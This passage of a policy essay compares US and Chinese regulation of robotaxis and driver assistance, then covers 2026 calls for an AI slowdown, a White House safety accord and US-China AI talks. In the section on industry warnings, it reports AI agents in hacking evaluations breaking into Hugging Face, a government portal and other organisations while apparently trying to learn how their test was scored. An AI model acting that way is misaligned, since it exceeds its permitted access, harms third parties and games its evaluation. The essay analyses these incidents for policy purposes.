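A second change that July, which lets manufacturers seek an exemption for vehicles they have already built, is more worrying. A company with hundreds of finished robotaxis in storage has more to lose from a refusal and may press the regulator harder for approval.

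Tesla bypassed the application by certifying up to 1,000 of its Cybercabs itself, although they also lack a steering wheel and pedals. By September 2026, NHTSA was investigating (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Zoox had at first certified its own vehicle too, and NHTSA ended its investigation of that decision only when it granted Zoox the demonstration exemption.

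### The crash reports that remained

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the reports. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team wanted to end this requirement, which Tesla disliked. Duffy kept the requirement but relaxed it in April 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise, merely because the car needed towing.

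Companies still have to report any driverless-vehicle crash that involves a death, a serious injury, a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment or a tow truck. The public therefore kept most of its information about robotaxis, but it lost some about assisted driving. Tesla's commercial interest explains that loss at least as well as competition with China does.

### The cap and the bills in Congress

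Congress considered raising the cap before competition with China over AI became a common theme in Washington. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have eventually let each manufacturer sell 100,000 exempt vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed it.

Two bills on driverless cars came before a House subcommittee in February 2026. The memo *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) describes "significant reforms" to the exemption process in a bill by Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The other bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would allow driverless cars without steering wheels or brake pedals as a general rule and require manufacturers to set out their evidence of safety in a document called a safety case.

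Bob Latta, who sponsored the SELF DRIVE Act, argued that it would strengthen the American position "especially as we compete with China", Fox News reports. Executives from Waymo and Tesla had made similar appeals to a Senate committee that month. The bill also limited what states could regulate. As introduced, it gave companies 30 days to report a crash and stopped states from demanding the same data, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). A truckers' association, whose members also had an interest in protecting their jobs, complained that companies might never have to show the government their safety cases.

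The subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, told colleagues that China was pulling ahead in autonomous vehicles, then withdrew her sponsorship and voted no (Smart Cities Dive (2026)). Like Commissioner Murray in 1956, she opposed the measure even though she believed in the race. The vote was more sensitive because a Waymo car had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica the month before.

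The full committee approved Guthrie's bill by 48 votes to 1, according to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, but Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) explains that the approved version lacked major provisions on driverless cars. In May, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a separate framework for driverless trucks. It would require them to be at least as safe as trucks with human drivers, and to have someone on board when carrying dangerous materials. The full House never voted on the highway bill that contained the framework. With that year's Congress almost over, Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicted that lawmakers would only extend the existing highway law.

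Congress had not raised the cap on sales of exempted vehicles by December 2026. On 22 July, Duffy was still asking it to "lift restrictive deployment caps", in a letter quoted in *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). But NHTSA may make the cap irrelevant without a vote in Congress. It is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, and expects that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary. A company whose vehicles meet the new standards could sell any number of them.

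### A stricter rule with the same rival in mind

Dingell's concern about China led her to support a ban. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 she and three other lawmakers from both parties announced an agreement to keep Chinese vehicles out of the United States. Business Today's *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042* reports that it would bar carmakers that are at least 20 per cent Chinese-owned, lowering the threshold to 15 per cent from 2030. The agreement builds on a rule that the Biden administration completed in January 2025 because connected cars might send drivers' data to Beijing.

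Such a ban could slow adoption. Waymo, which has the largest American fleet, installs its driving system in vans made by the Chinese company Zeekr for its newest vehicle, so it might need an exception or a new supplier. The existing rule also protects Waymo from Chinese competition in American cities such as Phoenix. Waymo competes with Chinese robotaxis in other countries, where exemptions from American standards help it only indirectly.

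### How China approves driverless cars

Chinese cities issue the permits for robotaxis. A company usually first tests its cars with a safety driver on board, then gets permission to carry passengers, remove the safety driver and charge fares. The city decides which roads or districts the company may use. Shenzhen adopted the first comprehensive city law on driverless cars in 2022. That year, Baidu's Apollo Go service began charging for rides without a safety driver in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing.

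Private manufacturers need approval from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to sell their cars. In November 2023 the ministry and three other agencies created a trial approval process for cars that drive themselves under set conditions, with a human ready to take over. The manufacturer applies together with a company that will operate the cars and a city that will host them. The ministry tests the car model before the cars go onto approved roads.

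The first two approvals came in December 2025. One Changan model may drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 kilometres an hour on certain roads in Chongqing. A model from BAIC's Arcfox brand may do so at up to 80 kilometres an hour on certain roads in Beijing. The ministry let only designated companies, not ordinary buyers, operate the cars. It took two years to go from announcing the approval route to approving two models for a few roads, so the government does not appear to have been rushing to catch up with Waymo.

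### The Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province. The car was not driverless, but a driver-assistance system was steering it at 116 kilometres an hour towards a lane closed for roadworks. By Xiaomi's account, the system warned of an obstacle, the driver took over, and the car hit the barrier at about 97 kilometres an hour, two to four seconds after the warning. A driver who had trusted the system had very little time to understand what was wrong and stop.

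On 16 April the ministry summoned carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do. It also told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. Carmakers also had to get approval before changing these systems through software updates. In September the ministry proposed compulsory safety standards for driver assistance, to apply from 2027.

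This tightening began before the crash. The ministry and the market regulator had issued a notice on software updates and misleading claims on 28 February, a month earlier. The April meeting was partly about enforcing that notice, though the deaths of three students probably explain why the ministry enforced it so quickly and publicly.

California took much longer to deal with the same problem. Its motor vehicle department accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading drivers with names such as "Autopilot". A judge agreed in December 2025, and Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing early in 2026. California and China reached similar rules on advertising, but California had to prove its case to a judge, while a Chinese ministry could impose the rules at a meeting.

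### Two fleets that stopped in the street

More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. The police suspected a system fault. Three national agencies then called in officials from the cities with robotaxis, and China stopped issuing new permits, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not enlarge their fleets or enter new cities. Baidu's rivals could keep running their existing cars, but Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan.

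The freeze ended after an industry-wide safety review that finished in late June. By late July, some cities were issuing permits again, and Shenzhen had lowered its barriers to entry (The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026)). The article interprets this as a sign that China was again prioritizing competition with the United States. But the end of the review would explain the timing without any American influence.

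Regulators had also stopped approvals for several months in late 2024, because of protests rather than safety. Wuhan residents had complained that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs, and regulators wanted to calm them. In both freezes, the Communist Party put stability ahead of the race with the United States.

San Francisco had a similar breakdown in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended its own service and restarted it about a day later. State regulators looked into the incident but left Waymo's permits in place.

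American regulators can react as strongly as Chinese ones when someone is badly hurt. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California regulators suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because they thought the company had withheld information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service the following year.

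Federal officials have been gentler. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA sent developers a letter warning of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing police and other emergency services. The letter set no performance standard and asked companies to bring solutions to meetings. Three weeks later NHTSA announced its package for faster deployment, which included work on new guidance about emergencies. Representative Kevin Mullin of California has proposed binding duties, including a requirement that companies answer a hotline within 30 seconds.

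### Fleets and crashes compared

Figures from late 2025 allow a rough comparison. Waymo had about 2,500 vehicles in five metropolitan areas and was providing around 450,000 paid rides a week. Baidu said Apollo Go was providing 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October. In April 2026, The Straits Times described Apollo Go as China's largest provider, with "hundreds of vehicles in more than a dozen cities".

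Baidu's figures are hard to reconcile with a fleet of fewer than 1,000 vehicles, because each would have had to complete more than 35 rides a day in Apollo Go's best week, compared with about 26 for Waymo. Either the fleet was larger or that week was unusual. China also has other large operators, including Pony AI and WeRide, so Waymo's lead over Apollo Go does not show that the United States had more robotaxis. On these figures, neither country's rules had prevented a large service.

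Safety is harder to compare because China publishes no equivalent of NHTSA's crash reports. A study largely by Waymo's own staff covered 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025 and found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That distance is too short to show much about deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so only about 0.7 deaths would be expected over that distance with average human drivers. Baidu describes its service as very safe, but outsiders cannot check that claim against reports of individual crashes.

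### Which came first

| Decision | Effect on caution | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| California suspends Cruise, October 2023 | Stricter | A pedestrian's injuries, 22 days earlier |
| China freezes permits, late 2024 | Stricter | Protests about jobs |
| US speeds up exemptions, April and June 2025 | Looser procedure, same safety test | Years of complaints from companies |
| China restricts testing and advertising, April 2025 | Stricter | The Xiaomi crash, 18 days earlier, and a notice in February |
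| China approves two self-driving models, December 2025 | Looser | A trial route announced in 2023 |
| China freezes permits, April 2026 | Stricter | The Wuhan breakdown, weeks earlier |
| China resumes permits, July 2026 | Looser | The end of a safety review |
| US exempts Zoox, July 2026 | Looser, with conditions | An application and public comments |

Each time the US or China loosened its rules, the other country's robotaxis had already made progress. This is weak evidence that rivalry prompted the changes, because companies in both countries announce a new city, vehicle or record every few weeks, so almost any decision would follow one. The Cruise suspension, the April 2025 restrictions and the 2026 freeze each followed an accident more closely than any loosening followed a particular advance by the rival. Officials also responded to those accidents by stopping or restricting the companies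 involved, while Duffy's appeals to China accompanied changes that companies had sought for years.

Accidents therefore affected caution more than rivalry did, especially in China. Rivalry may still have made Duffy's changes quicker or easier to defend. The pattern also fits poorly with Singer and Sheehan's theory that China tightens its AI rules when its leaders feel secure. China resumed issuing permits in early 2025 and approved the first self-driving models that December, both in a period when Singer and Sheehan consider those leaders confident.

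Driverless cars are unusually likely to prompt caution because their failures are easy to see and trace. A stalled robotaxi blocks a street in front of hundreds of people with phones, and investigators can usually tell which company's software was in control. By contrast, if hospital software missed 5 per cent of tumours where doctors would have missed 4, it would miss 100 more among 10,000 patients with cancer. Those cases would be spread over many hospitals and discovered months or years later, and no patient could tell whether a doctor would have found the tumour. A minister who hurried that software into use to beat a rival would be much less likely to face an incident like those in Wuhan or at Cruise.

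## Calls to slow down and US-China talks in 2026

In 2026, systems built by the companies with the most powerful AI models broke into other organisations' computers, and several of the industry's leaders asked for a slowdown. The break-ins were comparable to the accidents that led regulators to restrict driverless cars. If rivalry with China prevents caution, it should have done so here, because the warnings were strong and the obvious argument against a slowdown was that China would gain ground. Trump used that argument to refuse one, but within weeks he had also signed a safety accord with six companies and agreed to hold regular talks with Beijing.

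### Warnings from inside the industry

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, many of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

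Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the same theme, warning that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Amodei wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, because one company acting alone would not be enough. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

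Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. David Sacks, by then a former Trump adviser, suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies wanted rules that would hold back newer ones. He said they also feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. He may have been right about their motives, but companies that fear such lawsuits must think such an attack is possible.

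Sacks also told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. OpenAI paused training of its latest models that month after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. But a company that pauses alone risks losing customers to its competitors, so part of the pressure not to slow down comes from other American companies.

Some people who believe the US is in an AI race with China also worry about the technology's risks. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, ran an advertisement in 2025 urging Trump to win the "AI War". On 22 November 2026 he published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

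### Trump's refusal

On a trip to Ireland, Trump answered the calls for a slowdown by telling reporters "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. On 21 September he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat to an American victory, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). He had also cited competition with China in May, when he cancelled the signing of his order on model testing.

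But Trump gave other reasons in the same days. In a phone call with Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, he called the warnings "a hoax". He also claimed that strong regulation would bankrupt AI companies and that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would have no reason to slow down even if China had no AI industry. Trump's refusal is therefore clear evidence that he uses the race argument, but much weaker evidence that he would have decided differently without a rival.

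Three months earlier, in June, his own government had also banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that the White House had to use export control law because no AI safety law gave it the power. China was just as serious a competitor in June, so rivalry did not stop officials from acting once they believed there was a specific danger. But the country loses much less of its lead from a short ban on one company's models than it would from a general slowdown.

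### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after he called the warnings a hoax, Trump signed an accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI business. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding.

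The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also have announced how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying.

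The controls are meant to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is what the agents had done in July. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) adds that the controls will cover cyber and biological security, and that the companies will coordinate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

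If the companies keep these promises, they will be more careful than they were in the summer. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the published commitments limits how fast it may train or release a model. A company that misses a deadline does not break any law. Fear of losing to China might explain why Trump settled for voluntary promises, but his general dislike of regulation would also explain it.

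### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The two countries' only previous official AI dialogue, in May 2024, produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, held the first session of a new dialogue. They agreed to hold another by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

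The leaders confirmed the arrangement at their Washington summit later that week and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them an AI dialogue. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not only about superintelligence in the usual sense.

Neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House fact sheet does not define the term. The channel could still help prevent retaliation for an attack that neither government ordered. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but if they had broken into a Chinese power station, Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate American attack. A quick call could clear up that mistake,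 although it would not make the agents safer.

Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each has experience the other lacks, since Chinese tests concentrate on political content and American ones on hacking ability. But exchanging methods doesn't oblige either government to use them, and Bessent warned in the same speech against illusions about the countries' differences.

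Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. So the two governments were competing harder in the same week that they were discussing safety.

### Human control of military decisions

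The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", without mentioning armed forces. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding, that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

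Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether human involvement would mean that a commander approves a whole operation or confirms every strike. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single officer checking every target would have less than a minute and a half for each, even without sleeping. One general approval would change almost nothing, but a real check on every target would slow an attack or require many more officers.

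Each army also has a reason to choose the weaker interpretation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. In his memorandum, Hegseth asks the same of American forces. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

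### Would a slower America slow China?

Trump assumes that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down, but The Conversation's article argues that China would slow down too. Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power partly by distillation, which ties their progress to the American models they copy. The article uses Matt Sheehan's comparison of the United States to a speedboat and China to a water skier behind it, who slows down when the boat does.

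The obvious objection to slowing down is that China would use the time to catch up. Chinese companies could copy existing models and then continue on their own.

Both claims can be true at once. To illustrate the disagreement with invented figures, suppose American models advance one step a month and Chinese companies match each step three months later. Suppose also that without better models to copy, the Chinese companies would advance only a third of a step a month.

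| American policy for one year | American progress | Chinese progress | Who leads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 steps | 12 steps | United States, by 3 |
| Half speed | 6 steps | 7.5 steps | United States, by 1.5 |
| Complete halt | None | 6 steps | China, by 3 |

China slows down in both cases, but the United States loses its lead only if it halts for long enough. In this example, the United States stays ahead as long as it moves faster than China could alone.

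Nobody knows how fast that is. China's shortage of computing power suggests it is slow, but the researchers and large companies that Sheehan credits for most of China's progress would still be there if American companies slowed down. The United States could also try to prevent distillation directly, which would slow China without slowing American companies. The distillation argument therefore supports a moderate slowdown better than a long halt without China.

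The proposed slowdown would apply to training new models. Both countries could still put existing models into clinics and factories, so fear of falling behind in adoption is not a good reason to reject it.

### Talks, shared practices and a limit on speed

Talks require little sacrifice from either government. Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Both governments want to prevent these things, and neither loses ground to the other by doing so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve such discussions. If Chan is right, the lead that Trump cited as a reason not to slow down also made it easier for him to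 approve talks.

Shared safety practices would be more valuable than talks, especially if the contest resembles a stag hunt, because they would make it easier for each side to believe that the other was being careful. By early December the two governments had announced a plan to exchange testing methods but had not published a common test. Mistrust is only part of the difficulty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither government has an institution with the technical skill to evaluate models, authority over national security and access to the top leaders. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps, such as technical exchanges and joint exercises.

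An agreement to limit the pace of AI is much further away. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Chinese officials have asked for more AI rules than Trump wants. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for "globally applicable rules and standards" and human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He also wanted the two countries to develop AI together. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Neither man asked for slower development,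 and China's AI Plus plan still aims for rapid adoption. International rules might also help Beijing compete, since they would bind the United States, which has more computing power.

Congress could also press for a limit. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, and one of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development. Trump could veto such a law.

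Trump and Xi appear to have reached no further agreement on AI by early December. Trump expected to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The United States, the summit's host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
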